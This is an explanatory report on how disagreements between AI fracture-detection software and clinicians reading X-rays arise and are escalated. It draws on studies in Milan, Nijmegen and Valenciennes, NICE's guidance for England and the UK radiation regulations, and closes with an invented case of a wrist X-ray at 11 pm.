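# Disagreement between AI and clinicians in fracture detection, and how it should be escalated

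## How a suspected fracture is read and where the AI result enters

AI fracture-detection software analyses X-rays and marks places where a bone may be broken. Hospitals use it mainly in emergency departments and urgent care centres, where the first person to read an X-ray is often not an imaging specialist. Sometimes the software's result differs from a clinician's conclusion about the same X-ray, which is called a disagreement, or discordance. An escalation route is the agreed process for referring an unresolved disagreement, within a set time, to a named person with authority to decide.

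Hospitals want the software because fractures are easy to miss. NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024), a scoping document from the body that issues national health guidance in England, cites research showing that diagnoses are missed or delayed in around 3% to 10% of cases. It attributes these errors to crowded departments, constant interruptions, poor viewing screens and inexperienced readers. It covers five products, including BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, and RBfracture, from Radiobotics in Copenhagen. UK radiation rules require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray, so none of the products may be used alone, and there is always a human reading that the AI result could contradict.

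### From triage to the definitive report

When a woman comes to an English emergency department with a swollen wrist after falling on her outstretched hand, a nurse, a doctor or an advanced clinical practitioner (an experienced professional with extra clinical training) examines her and requests an X-ray. A diagnostic radiographer takes it, and in some hospitals adds a short comment on what it shows. The person treating her, who may be an emergency nurse practitioner, an advanced practitioner, a physiotherapist or an emergency doctor, does the initial reading. That person then decides whether she goes home with advice, gets a cast and a fracture clinic appointment, needs surgery, or should have a CT or MRI scan first.

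All of this usually happens in one short visit. Emergency departments in England dealt with 74.1% of patients within four hours in February 2026, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026).

A radiologist or a specially trained reporting radiographer writes the definitive report separately from the initial reading. In its guideline on non-complex fractures, NICE says this should happen before the patient leaves the emergency department, which is called hot reporting. If the nurse practitioner overlooked a fracture, hot reporting means our patient only has to spend some extra time in the waiting room. Without it, she goes home based on the initial reading, and the department has to act on the report whenever it arrives. Clinical experts told NICE that hot reporting is not always possible and that delays range from days to weeks.

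National figures are roughly consistent with them. According to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025), 33% of X-rays from emergency departments and inpatient wards had a report on the same day and 57% by the end of the next day. These figures include chest X-rays as well as wrist X-rays, so the wait for a suspected fracture could be shorter or longer. Reporting is slowly getting faster. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026), which counts X-rays from every source including family doctors, shows that 39% had a same-day report in March 2026, up from 36% a year earlier, and that the median wait was one day.

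A second national standard is looser than the guideline. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) allows 12 hours to report an emergency patient's X-ray, ideally under four during working hours, and sets a maximum of four weeks for any scan. A department can therefore meet the 12-hour limit and still send most of its patients home before anyone has written a report. National data cannot show how often departments meet the 12-hour limit because the dataset records dates, not hours.

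Experts told NICE that most centres report X-rays in the order they arrive, so an image on which the software and the nurse practitioner disagree waits its turn unless someone prioritises it. Many centres send their out-of-hours reporting to an outside company, and the same experts said that those reports vary in quality and often conflict with in-house opinion.

Other countries have the same gap. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, note that in many hospitals no radiologist reads an out-of-hours X-ray until the following morning. Their West Virginia hospital graded each discrepancy from 1 (no further action) to 4 (return to the department). Often the patient has left by the time a reading changes. In Toronto, Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy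 by radiology trainees*, followed 28 trainee readings that a senior radiologist later revised. The median delay was under five hours, yet 19 of the 28 patients had already left. The most common scan was an abdominal CT, so the study is evidence about timing rather than fractures. Sometimes the report never comes. *Reducing risk in the emergency department* cites a review of one Queensland hospital between 2011 and 2014, which found 238,453 X-rays without a radiologist's definitive report.

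### What the software does with the image

The radiographer's images go into the hospital's picture archive, where every clinician opens them, and the archive automatically forwards them to the software. BoneView, for example, uses an algorithm that Gleamer trained on 44,649 radiographs to find suspicious regions and assign each a confidence level. If the confidence is high enough, the software draws a rectangle around the region on a copy of the image. It then sends back the marked copies, with an optional summary image that gives one result for the whole examination, and leaves the originals unchanged. This description comes from Gleamer's summary to the US device regulator, the FDA (2023). In *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection*, a study of spine X-rays, the results came back within minutes.

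BoneView ordinarily gives one of three results. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026), a study from Semmelweis University in Budapest, gives the thresholds as 90% or more for positive, 50% to 90% for doubtful and below 50% for negative. BoneView marks a positive finding with a solid box and a doubtful one with a broken line, and one solid box makes the whole examination positive. RBfracture uses the same three categories and style of box, according to *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of scaphoid fractures*, which tested both products.

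A fourth output, "not available", is for images outside the product's approved uses. BoneView, for instance, does not analyse the skull, face or neck. A hurried reader could mistake the absence of boxes on such an image for an all-clear, when the software has not analysed it.

The algorithm works on the image alone. Where the wrist hurts, and how the patient fell, play no part in the score.

The experts NICE consulted expected the main user of the AI result to be the clinician who first reads the X-ray. A radiographer could also use it when commenting on the X-ray, and in Budapest radiologists could consult it while writing their reports. Who has to deal with a disagreement therefore depends on the stage at which the result is used.

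### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Two measures describe how well a reader, human or software, performs. Sensitivity is the share of fractures that the reader detects. Specificity is the share of fracture-free cases that the reader calls clear.

Suppose that 1,000 adults have X-rays and 250 of them have a fracture. In the adult test results that Gleamer gave the FDA, BoneView had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 81.1% when any box counted as a detection. When only solid boxes counted, sensitivity fell to 84.1% and specificity rose to 93.2%. For the 1,000 patients that works out as follows:

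| | Any box counts | Only solid boxes count |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures detected (of 250) | 232 | 210 |
| Fractures missed | 18 | 40 |
| False alarms (of 750 without a fracture) | 142 | 51 |
| Correctly called clear | 608 | 699 |

Moving to the higher threshold spares 91 people a false alarm but misses a fracture in 22 more people. With a given algorithm, changing the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other, and the right balance depends on what happens after the algorithm marks a suspected fracture. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a second look at the image, but a good deal more if the patient leaves in a plaster cast.

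In the same table, the difference between the columns gives the number of patients with a doubtful result, meaning a broken-line box and no solid one. Of these, 22 had a fracture and 91 did not. So about one in five doubtful results here is a real fracture, compared with four in five positive results. If the two settings correspond to the 50% and 90% thresholds, as the style of the boxes suggests, a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that the bone is broken. A clinician who reads the score as a probability will probably be too worried by doubtful results. The proportions would change with the share of patients who have fractures, and perhaps with later versions of the software.

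Hospitals also need to know which threshold a published figure is based on. Gurabi and colleagues and the spine study both counted every doubtful result as positive, so a department that tells its staff to act only on solid boxes should expect to miss more fractures than such studies report.

### How the two readings can differ

The most familiar disagreement arises when the software draws a box on an X-ray that the clinician thinks is clear. The box may mark a fracture the clinician missed or it may be a false alarm, and it looks the same in both cases. Gurabi and colleagues describe a 44-year-old man who kicked a stone and arrived with an egg-sized swelling at the ankle. BoneView boxed a small piece of bone beside the joint. An expert reviewer ruled out a fracture; the bone was an *os subfibulare*, a harmless extra bone that some people have. The swelling may have made the false alarm more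 believable. Old, healed fractures can also trigger false alarms, and experts warned NICE that staff without specialist training may be less confident about overruling the software when it marks one.

In the reverse case, the clinician sees a fracture but the software reports none. The clinician may then defer to the software and send home a patient with a broken bone. A negative result also doesn't rule out other abnormalities, because a program that detects only fractures will miss a bone tumour or a collapsed lung on the same image.

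The AI may also return a doubtful result when the clinician is sure of their own reading. Whether this counts as a disagreement depends on whether staff are told to treat doubtful results as positive or negative. If doubtful counts as positive, the result conflicts with the reading of a nurse practitioner who is sure that the wrist is intact, whereas if it counts as negative, it conflicts with the reading of a clinician who is sure that the wrist is broken. Without a rule, each member of staff will decide privately how to treat the result.

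Two readers can also agree that there is a fracture but differ on where it is or how many there are. In the Budapest study, a 70-year-old woman had broken both bones of the lower leg just below the knee, and BoneView drew a single box around the two breaks. According to the study, the algorithm finds regions and draws rectangles around them, but it cannot trace separate structures inside a region. In the spine study, a box occasionally fell between two vertebrae, so it was unclear which one the software had marked. A log that records only "fracture" or "no fracture" would show agreement in both cases, although treatment may depend on the location or number of fractures.

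When the radiologist and the software both miss a fracture, there is no disagreement, so an escalation route that starts from one cannot catch the error. A 41-year-old woman came to the Budapest clinic with persistent pain in her left wrist the day after an injury at home. She had a small fracture of the triquetrum, one of the wrist bones, faintly visible on the side view only. Both the radiologist and the software missed it. A clinician who takes the pain seriously despite two negative readings can catch such a fracture, as can someone else who reviews the image later.

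### Why it matters who is disagreeing

Suppose the software draws a box around a suspected fracture in the wrist of the woman who fell, but the reader thinks the X-ray is clear. How seriously to take the box depends a good deal on who the reader is.

NICE's committee papers (2024) summarise a test by Bachmann and colleagues in which trauma nurses, reading without AI, detected 58% of fractures and correctly cleared 60% of the fracture-free cases. Before they had the software, the Budapest radiologists correctly identified 93% of patients with fractures and 98% of those without. At these rates, the nurses would call 555 of the earlier 1,000 patients clear, and 105 of those (19%) would have a fracture. The radiologists would call 753 clear, and about 17 of those (roughly 2%) would have a fracture. This comparison is crude because the two groups read different X-rays and there were only two nurses,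 but the direction is hard to doubt. When the AI draws a box on an X-ray that the reader has called clear, the box is far more likely to be right if the reader is inexperienced than if the reader is a specialist.

The two also have different resources. A nurse practitioner at eleven at night has the patient in the room and can press on the wrist to find where it hurts, repeat the examination, ask a senior doctor, or treat the wrist as broken until someone more expert has looked. But a radiologist may not be available until morning, and the definitive report could be days away. Some hospitals make sure there is somebody to ask overnight. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* describes one where senior trainee radiologists write preliminary reports overnight, with a specialist on call as backup, and a fully qualified radiologist checks each report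 the next day.

The radiologist who writes the definitive report is trained to dismiss an *os subfibulare* with some confidence, but usually cannot examine the patient. If the radiologist dismisses the AI's box, the case will often close, because normally no one reads the image again, even though NICE accepts that specialists also miss fractures. Agreeing with the box overturns the initial reading on which the woman went home, so someone has to telephone her and ask her to come back.

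## Milan: disagreements found the next morning

When a radiologist finds a fracture that the initial reading missed, someone has to recall the patient. An orthopaedic hospital in Milan handles this with a routine built around a discrepancy register, a log of cases where the later reading differed from the first. In February 2025 the hospital gave its night staff BoneView, an AI tool that detects fractures, and kept the routine unchanged. Its experience shows how a system designed for disagreements between people works when software also reads the X-rays.

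### When the second reading does not reach the patient

NHS Resolution's *Clinical negligence claims in Emergency Departments in England* (2022) shows what can happen when such a routine is missing or fails. The organisation, which handles negligence claims against the health service, reviewed 78 successful claims over fractures that emergency departments missed between 2015 and 2018. In 28 of them nobody took a suitable X-ray, almost always because the clinician had diagnosed a soft-tissue injury such as a sprain. The other 50 patients had the right X-ray, but the emergency clinician misread it in 43 of those cases.

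The definitive report should catch the emergency clinician's errors, but reporting also failed in 24 of the 50 cases. The reporter made a mistake in 16 of them, and in the other eight the report was late, missing or slow to reach the treating clinician. The emergency clinician erred in 43 of the 50 cases, so both the clinician and the reporter must have erred in at least nine.

A correct report helps the patient only if someone acts on it. One patient fell and hurt their face, elbow and wrist. The emergency clinician saw no fracture and sent them home without follow-up. Two days later the reporter found one, but the hospital took another five weeks to recall the patient. In another case, the reporter identified a wedge fracture (a partly collapsed vertebra) three days after the visit, but the emergency department did not receive the report. In a third, the radiologist saw a broken collarbone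 but thought it might be an old injury, and nobody arranged follow-up. NHS Resolution found that the emergency clinician failed to act on advice, or acted late, in 16 of the 78 claims.

For 61 of the patients, the main harm was pain, usually until someone made the right diagnosis. Eight were left with lasting loss of function or a deformity, often because the bone had healed in the wrong position. Two died, one of them an older person with a broken hip. Two emergency clinicians had read that patient's X-ray as clear, and the patient spent five weeks trying to walk on the hip before a family doctor looked at the image and saw the fracture.

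Claims are a poor guide to how often the process breaks down, because a case enters the review only if the hospital harmed someone and that person sued successfully. They are better evidence of where it breaks down. NHS Resolution recommended a standard "safety net" protocol to make sure that a competent person reports the X-ray promptly, the result reaches both the clinician and the patient, and somebody acts on it.

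### How often emergency staff and radiologists differ

Tranovich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which emergency doctors and radiologists disagreed on anything from about 1% to 48% of X-rays, with the highest figures coming from chest X-rays. Four hospitals that counted fractures, alone or with other findings, report rates between about 1% and 10%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted. At the low end, *Radiologic discrepancies in diagnosis of fractures in a Dutch teaching emergency department* (Mattijssen-Horstink, Langeraar and colleagues, 2020) reports that emergency staff in Nijmegen missed 289 of 25,957 fractures, or 1.1%. At the high end, *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution* (Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues, 2023) reports that emergency doctors in Valenciennes, in northern France, misread the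 X-rays of 172 of 1,772 patients, or 9.7%. This gap doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in skill, because the Nijmegen study counted only missed fractures, whereas the Valenciennes study included chest X-rays and also counted over-calls, where a doctor reports something that isn't there.

The rates at two hospitals fall in between. In Poitiers, emergency doctors and radiologists disagreed on 6.6% of patients with a suspected limb fracture (Herpe, Nelken and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Limb Radiographic Fracture Recognition*). The West Virginia hospital that Tranovich and colleagues studied had 1,044 discrepancies in 16,111 readings (6.5%), but nearly half of its X-rays were of the chest.

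About three-quarters of the West Virginia discrepancies needed no action, most of the rest needed only a phone call, and 20 led to a return visit. Missed fractures are more serious. In Nijmegen, 27 of the 289 needed surgery and another 132 needed a cast or brace.

The Valenciennes study also gives an idea of how AI would change these numbers. The hospital was not using AI at the time, and a radiologist normally reported each X-ray within 12 hours on working days and 24 hours at weekends. Parpaleix and colleagues compared the emergency and radiology reports and found that they differed for 190 patients. A senior radiologist reviewed these cases and judged that the first radiologist was wrong in 18 of them, about one in ten. The others were the 172 errors by emergency doctors.

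The researchers then ran the stored X-rays through Milvue Suite, a French product that looks for fractures, dislocations, fluid in the elbow joint and four chest abnormalities. It gave the right answer for 155 of the 172 patients whose X-rays the doctors had misread, or 90%. That figure alone doesn't justify deferring to the software, because it covers only cases the doctors got wrong. The software misread the X-rays of 211 patients in total, and the doctors had read 194 of those correctly.

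If the software had been running that summer, and the doctors had reached the same conclusions, it would have contradicted them on 349 patients, or one in five. The doctors would have been right slightly more often than the software. The published sensitivity and specificity figures make it possible to work out how those 349 cases divide:

| | Software right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags an X-ray the doctor called clear (189) | 32 | 157 |
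| Software clears an X-ray the doctor called abnormal (160) | 123 | 37 |

When the software flagged an X-ray that the doctor had cleared, it was right only about one time in six. When it cleared an X-ray that the doctor had called abnormal, it was right about three times in four, because these doctors wrongly called X-rays abnormal far more often (133 times) than they missed an abnormality (39 times). The software also missed seven of those 39.

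These proportions are rough. The study counted doubtful results as positive for both the doctors and the software, which inflates the number of false alarms for each. Nobody rechecked the patients on whom the emergency doctor and the radiologist had agreed, so some of the 157 apparent false alarms may be real injuries that both had missed. The first author is a co-founder of Milvue. Even so, a department that switches on such software should expect many more disagreements than it had between its own staff, and it can't assume that either the software or the doctors will usually be right.

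### Nights at the Galeazzi hospital

The Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio hospital in Milan specialises in orthopaedics, and its emergency department treats minor injuries. A qualified orthopaedist with between 5 and 30 years of trauma experience is there day and night, supported by trainees. A radiologist is there for only 12 hours a day. *Differences between orthopaedic evaluation and radiological reports of conventional radiographs* (Catapano, Albano and colleagues, 2017), a study of the same hospital in 2016, reports that no radiologist was on call at night. The orthopaedist reads the X-ray alone, treats the patient and usually sends them home.

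The next morning a radiologist reviews every X-ray from the night. If the radiologist disagrees with the orthopaedist's reading, the radiologist and the orthopaedist on duty fill in a discrepancy form together and enter the patient in the register. The hospital can then recall the patient, examine them again, take more images if necessary and change the treatment.

Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026), in *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, used this register to find out whether BoneView helped. From February 2025 the orthopaedist examined the patient, ordered the X-ray and, a few minutes later, saw the images together with the software's solid and dotted boxes. The study compared the five months before the change with the five months after it:

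| | September 2024 to January 2025, without AI | February to June 2025, with BoneView |
|---|---|---|
| Patients X-rayed at night | 13,813 | 14,842 |
| All recalls | 31 (0.22%) | 27 (0.18%) |
| Recalls involving a fracture | 26 | 25 |
| because of a missed fracture | 16 | 13 |
| to reassess a known fracture | 8 | 7 |
| for extra X-ray views | 0 | 3 |
| for a CT scan | 2 | 2 |
| Treatment changed | 9 (0.07%) | 7 (0.05%) |

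The paper gives the rates in the last row as 0.0006% and 0.0005%, about a hundred times too low. Nine out of 13,813 is 0.00065 as a proportion, or about 0.07%, so somebody probably added a percent sign without converting the number. The correct rates are still very low. All 16 patients whose treatment changed had a missed fracture, and none needed surgery.

The fall in recalls could easily be chance. If BoneView made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about two out of five such comparisons (p = 0.42). With so few recalls, the data fit anything from a halving of the recall rate to a rise of about a third. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 0.22% to 0.18% would take about 175,000 patients in each period, the one without the software and the one with it. At this hospital, each period would have to cover five years of nights.

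Albano and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small, and conclude that it provides no evidence for giving orthopaedists the software at night. That seems fair for this hospital, where the orthopaedists had only 16 recorded misses in five months. Even perfect software could have prevented only about three a month. The result is much less informative about a department where nurse practitioners or junior doctors read the X-rays.

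Leipzig comes closer to that situation. In the children's emergency department there, surgical trainees with three months to four years of experience read X-rays out of hours, and at least two specialist radiologists review every case at a conference the next day. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, switched Milvue's software on every second day. The radiologists revised 35 of 405 readings (8.6%) made without the software and 15 of 262 (5.7%) made with it. Eight of the revised cases without the software and one with it needed a relevant change of treatment. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction as in Milan, and comparing alternate days is fairer than comparing one season with another. The trainees asked a senior colleague for advice about as often with the software (12.5% of cases)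 as without it (14.3%), so the AI did not noticeably replace a second opinion from a person.

In Poitiers the drop was statistically significant. After the hospital introduced BoneView, disagreements between emergency doctors and radiologists fell from 118 in 1,780 patients (6.6%) to 98 in 1,940 (5.1%). Herpe and colleagues report no improvement in the disagreements that mattered for treatment, because these made up about 55% of the total in both periods. But they fell from 3.7% to 2.7% of all patients, so "no improvement" is too pessimistic, although this drop could be due to chance.

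### What the register does well

The Milan routine deals with several of the failures in the English claims. The radiologist checks every night X-ray the next morning, so no image waits for weeks. The two specialists fill in the form together, which makes it hard for a report to get lost between departments. The entry also leads directly to a decision about whether to recall the patient.

Other hospitals divide the work differently. In West Virginia, the emergency doctor on the day shift writes up each discrepancy and grades how serious it is, and nurses make the phone calls. The doctor who made the original reading doesn't grade their own mistake, although Tranovich and colleagues note that nobody is formally trained to do the grading.

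Nijmegen gathers reports of missed fractures from the most sources. One emergency physician collects the forms, which can come from a meeting of emergency physicians and surgeons every weekday morning, a radiologist's phone call, or the outpatient clinic about a week later. Staff also log patients who return on their own or are sent back by a family doctor. The hospital found 73% of its missed fractures within 24 hours, mostly at the morning meeting. Emergency doctors missed 1.4% of fractures in the first three years and 0.8% in the next three. Mattijssen-Horstink and colleagues suggest that repeatedly showing doctors their missed cases may be the reason for the drop.

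The extra routes matter because radiologists miss fractures too. Of the 289 fractures in the Nijmegen register, the radiologist had also missed 94. Surgeons found 59 of these at the meeting or in the clinic, but all three groups missed the other 35 until the patients sought help again. Milan's register depends on the radiologist's reading alone, so it would probably have recorded none of the 94.

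A register also depends on staff recording each disagreement. In 2016, long before BoneView, Catapano and colleagues found 337 discrepancies among 13,561 patients in Milan, and 147 of them changed the patient's treatment. In the five months before the software arrived, a similar number of patients produced 31 recalls and nine changes of treatment. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the earlier study counted every discrepancy and the later one counted recalls. But a change of treatment should mean much the same in both, and the number of changes fell sixteenfold. The orthopaedists may have become much better, or staff may now record fewer cases. The register can't show which, because unrecorded disagreements don't appear in it.

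Incomplete records would also affect the conclusion about BoneView. At the earlier rate, the second period would have produced 33 recalls instead of 27, so six forgotten forms could explain the difference.

### What the register cannot show

Staff did not record BoneView's result in the register. This helped to keep the trainee who extracted the data from knowing which cases came from the AI period, but it also means the register doesn't show what BoneView reported for the 13 later misses, which would be the most useful thing to know about them. The orthopaedist may have overruled a solid box around the fracture or chosen to ignore a doubtful result, or BoneView may have missed the fracture too. If orthopaedists were overruling correct alerts, the hospital would need to look at how they make that decision, but changing how they respond to alerts would not prevent these misses if the software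 had missed the same fractures.

With only thirteen cases, someone could open the marked copies, if the hospital kept them, and sort them in an afternoon. But the copies would not show whether the orthopaedist noticed the box or, if they did, why they dismissed it.

The register also leaves out every correct override. When an orthopaedist dismisses a false alarm and the radiologist agrees the next morning, nobody fills in a form because there is no discrepancy. In the Valenciennes figures, there would have been about five of these correct dismissals for every fracture that the doctors missed and the software caught. Without a record of these dismissals, the hospital can't work out how often its orthopaedists are right to overrule the software, and a review of the register would make overriding look more dangerous than it is.

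From February 2025, the morning radiologist who checked the orthopaedists' work could also see BoneView's marks, whereas before then the radiologist read without AI. This could distort the comparison in either direction. If the marks help the radiologist find more fractures, the register gains misses that would previously have gone unnoticed, and the orthopaedists seem to do worse. But if both readers trust the software, they may overlook the same unmarked fracture, which would make the orthopaedists seem to do better.

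Albano and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but argue that it doesn't weaken the study. They cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 67% to 80% with almost no loss of specificity. This is an odd defence, because if AI also improves radiologists, the standard for judging the orthopaedists changed halfway through the study. The three recalls for extra X-ray views may be an example. All three came after BoneView was introduced, and Albano and colleagues report that the software had highlighted the suspected fractures. The orthopaedist seems to have passed over the alerts at night, and the radiologist seems to have acted on them in the morning. The study contains no stronger evidence of an override.

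A larger British trial will have the same weakness, because the staff who write the definitive reports will also see the software's marks. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of RBfracture, which began recruiting in four NHS trusts in January 2026. But each site switches the software on and off in alternate months, and the trial counts unnecessary fracture clinic referrals as well as recalls, so it should detect over-calls, which have no separate category in the Milan results.

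The Milan workflow has no separate step for overnight disagreements between the orthopaedist and the software. An orthopaedist who doubted a solid box had no radiologist in the building to ask. If they rejected the finding, the patient was treated on the orthopaedist's reading, and the disagreement was entered in the register only if the radiologist sided with the software the next day.

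## England: national guidance that requires a local protocol but does not write it

English hospitals that use fracture software are supposed to have what Milan lacked, a rule for disagreements between staff and the software. When NICE allowed four products into the NHS, it said hospitals would need local protocols for this, but it did not write one or list what one should cover. The radiation regulations leave much the same gap.

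### Four products for two years

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (14 January 2025) is an early value assessment, which NICE issues when a technology looks promising but there is too little evidence for a final decision. Hospitals can use AZmed's Rayvolve and Milvue's TechCare Alert for patients of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture for patients aged two and over. NICE restricted a fifth product, qMSK, to research because it found no studies comparing clinicians' readings with and without the software.

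The permission comes with conditions. Each product needs regulatory approval, which includes meeting NHS England's criteria for digital technology. The companies must arrange to collect the missing evidence, confirm every year that the work is on track, and submit the results after two years (January 2027, counted from publication). If they don't, NICE can withdraw the guidance.

NICE based its decision on 16 studies, which typically found that clinicians detected more fractures with the software and raised no more false alarms. In one study of BoneView, emergency doctors' sensitivity rose from 61% to 74%. But none of the studies took place in UK urgent care, and the readers usually saw the X-ray without the patient or the notes. Clinical experts told the committee that the unaided readers did worse than they would expect of staff in practice, which could make the software look more useful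 than it is.

The committee still rated the clinical risk as low. It reasoned that staff use the software on top of standard care, so a health professional makes every treatment decision. A radiologist or reporting radiographer still writes the definitive report, which the committee described as a safety net for fractures that the AI misses. Finally, the evidence, though flawed, suggested that the software improves accuracy.

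### What NICE says about disagreement

NICE states the requirement in two sentences. It says that "clear local protocols will need to be in place" so that professionals are "confident about what action to take when there is disagreement" with the AI. Section 3.21, which records the committee's discussion, repeats the point in almost the same words and attributes it to the clinical experts. Neither passage defines a disagreement, so each hospital has to decide whether a doubtful result counts as one.

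NICE also suggests that staff could interpret the X-ray before they look at the AI result. This is meant to prevent over-reliance and loss of skill, but it would also help reveal disagreements, because a nurse practitioner who opens the AI-marked copy first may never form a separate opinion to compare with the AI result.

In NICE's *Draft Guidance themed comments*, the Royal Osteoporosis Society, a patient charity, questioned what value the AI could add if a professional has to read the image first. NICE answered that reading first maintains skills and limits over-reliance on the AI. That seems right, since people often seek a second opinion after forming their own. But when the AI disagrees with the reader, its opinion is only useful if the reader knows what to do next.

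The Society and College of Radiographers, the UK professional body, came closest to asking for that missing instruction. It passed on a question from a consultant radiographer, who asked whether staff should acknowledge the AI finding and record their agreement or disagreement in the patient's notes and the formal report. The radiographer also warned that many people in a hospital, including temporary staff, may see the AI's marks when they cannot see the formal report.

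NICE replied that communication and the training of hospital staff were outside the scope of its assessment. It added that the software is a decision support tool and that the interpreter "holds responsibility for the final decision whether or not they agree" with it.

This leaves the question about records unanswered. It also does less to settle responsibility than it seems to, because the treating clinician and the reporter both interpret most of these X-rays. A clinician who is responsible for a decision at 11 pm may still not know whom to ask for help. Staff won't learn this from product training either. NICE expects the companies to train staff to use the software, and a company can explain what a broken-line box means, but it doesn't know who is on call at a particular hospital.

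NICE does name one route, for suspected physical abuse. Mid Yorkshire, an NHS trust, commented that if a fracture does not fit the account of how it happened, staff must discuss the case with radiology immediately and obtain a formal report. The trust advised against relying on AI for these patients. In response, NICE added the experts' view that clinicians would refer suspected physical abuse to radiology for further review, and that AI would not change this. The clinician's suspicion triggers the referral, so the route is the same whether the software marks a fracture, clears the image or returns a doubtful result. But NICE left out the word "immediately", so even this route has no time limit.

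### What the radiation regulations settle

The law in Great Britain is clearer about who may read an X-ray. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (IR(ME)R) require the employer, here the hospital, to take steps to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every patient's X-ray. They define this as interpreting the information from the exposure, including its outcome and implications. Only an "operator" may do the evaluation, meaning someone the employer has entitled to do it under its written procedures. Operators must be adequately trained, unless they are supervised trainees, and each is responsible for the tasks they carry out.

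Since October 2024, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have extended the definition of "equipment" to software, including AI, that directly assists an operator with a clinical evaluation. BoneView is therefore legally equipment that an operator uses, like the X-ray machine. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* adds that such software may support an evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously", so a hospital can't file the AI result alone as the reading.

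Staff other than radiologists can do the evaluation. *Clinical Evaluation* (2025), an advice sheet from the British Institute of Radiology, counts readings by trained emergency department staff before the formal report as evaluation. On that view, a nurse practitioner is an operator responsible for her own reading, as the reporter is for theirs.

IR(ME)R does not allow software to make the final judgement, but it doesn't specify when a human reader should seek another opinion. Operators must cooperate with other specialists "as appropriate", which can be interpreted in many ways. The regulations also set no deadline for the evaluation, though the government guidance recommends that it be accurate and timely enough to contribute to the patient's care.

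The regulations could still help a hospital enforce its own rule. Operators must comply with their employer's written procedures, which govern how staff record evaluations. If a hospital included instructions for recording disagreements in those procedures, staff would probably have a legal duty to follow them.

BIR also recommends escalation pathways through which the person reading an image immediately tells the clinician who requested it about urgent or unexpected findings. A nurse practitioner who doubts an AI alert needs a different pathway, one for getting help from someone with more expertise in reading images. BIR advises other departments to consult radiology before they adopt AI, and they could use that consultation to agree on such a pathway.

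### An invented patient at 11 pm

In this invented case, a 30-year-old warehouse worker trips, lands on her hand and arrives at an urgent care centre at 11 pm with a sore wrist. The nurse practitioner finds the whole wrist a little tender, with no single painful spot, and sees no fracture on the X-ray. The AI software draws a solid box on the scaphoid, a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist. No radiologist is in the building, and the definitive report will take several days.

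In its comments to NICE, Mid Yorkshire called scaphoid fractures notoriously difficult, said that they carry the highest litigation, and asked NICE to look at how accurately the software identifies them. The available evidence didn't allow a separate analysis, so NICE added fracture type to the subgroups that future studies should examine.

The nurse practitioner can't resolve the disagreement by always trusting the AI or always trusting the clinician. *Evaluation of the use of artificial intelligence* (Dubreucq Guerif, Agut and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of limb X-rays from 4,475 adults in an emergency department. According to a summary by Gleamer, which makes BoneView, the AI and the emergency doctor disagreed in 603 cases, and a radiologist then decided who was right, confirming a fracture in 282. The doctor had missed 220 of these fractures and identified the other 62.

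If each case was a simple disagreement about whether there was a fracture, the software must have missed those 62. The other 321 cases had no fracture, and the summary does not divide them into false alarms by the software and false alarms by the doctors. But even if all 321 were false alarms by the software, its box would have been right in 220 of the 541 cases where the doctor saw no fracture, or 41%. The equivalent figure in Valenciennes, where the study also covered chest X-rays, was 17%. Because the figures vary so much, a hospital can't assume that a published one applies to its own staff and patients.

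NICE's answer to the radiographers leaves the decision to the nurse practitioner, who has already disagreed with the software. If she keeps to her opinion and the scaphoid is broken, the patient goes home without treatment. If she gives way to a false alarm, the patient may spend days in a cast and lose pay for a healthy wrist. The doctor on duty might agree with her while the radiographer who took the X-ray agrees with the software, and NICE doesn't say whose view should prevail.

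Asking the clinician to look again would help, but perhaps not enough. In the French study, the emergency doctors re-read the disputed X-rays with the AI's help and still missed about 128 of the 282 confirmed fractures (45%). Presumably, the software had marked many of these and the doctors rejected them a second time.

The local protocol needs to set a deadline for resolving the disagreement. Unless someone marks the case as urgent, the X-ray joins the ordinary reporting queue, and a real fracture goes untreated until the report arrives and somebody acts on it. If the AI has marked a fracture that isn't there and the nurse practitioner has put the wrist in a cast as a precaution, the patient has to wear the cast until someone rules the fracture out. Requiring an answer before discharge would prevent both harms, but at 11 pm there may be nobody available to give one.

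**How should staff treat the wrist in the meantime?** This may matter more to the patient than whether the AI or the clinician is right. A broken wrist can be injured further if it is left unsupported, while a cast makes a healthy wrist stiff and unusable for a few days. Staff face a similar choice without AI when an examination suggests a fracture that the X-ray does not show. NICE's external assessors, from the University of Exeter, expected hospitals to keep treating high-risk suspected fractures as a precaution, because clinicians using the software still miss some fractures.

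If our patient had been tender over the scaphoid alone, the nurse practitioner might well have supported the wrist whatever the software reported. The AI result matters more here because the examination was inconclusive. It could also do harm when the scaphoid is tender but the software finds nothing, if a reassured clinician skips a precaution she would otherwise have taken.

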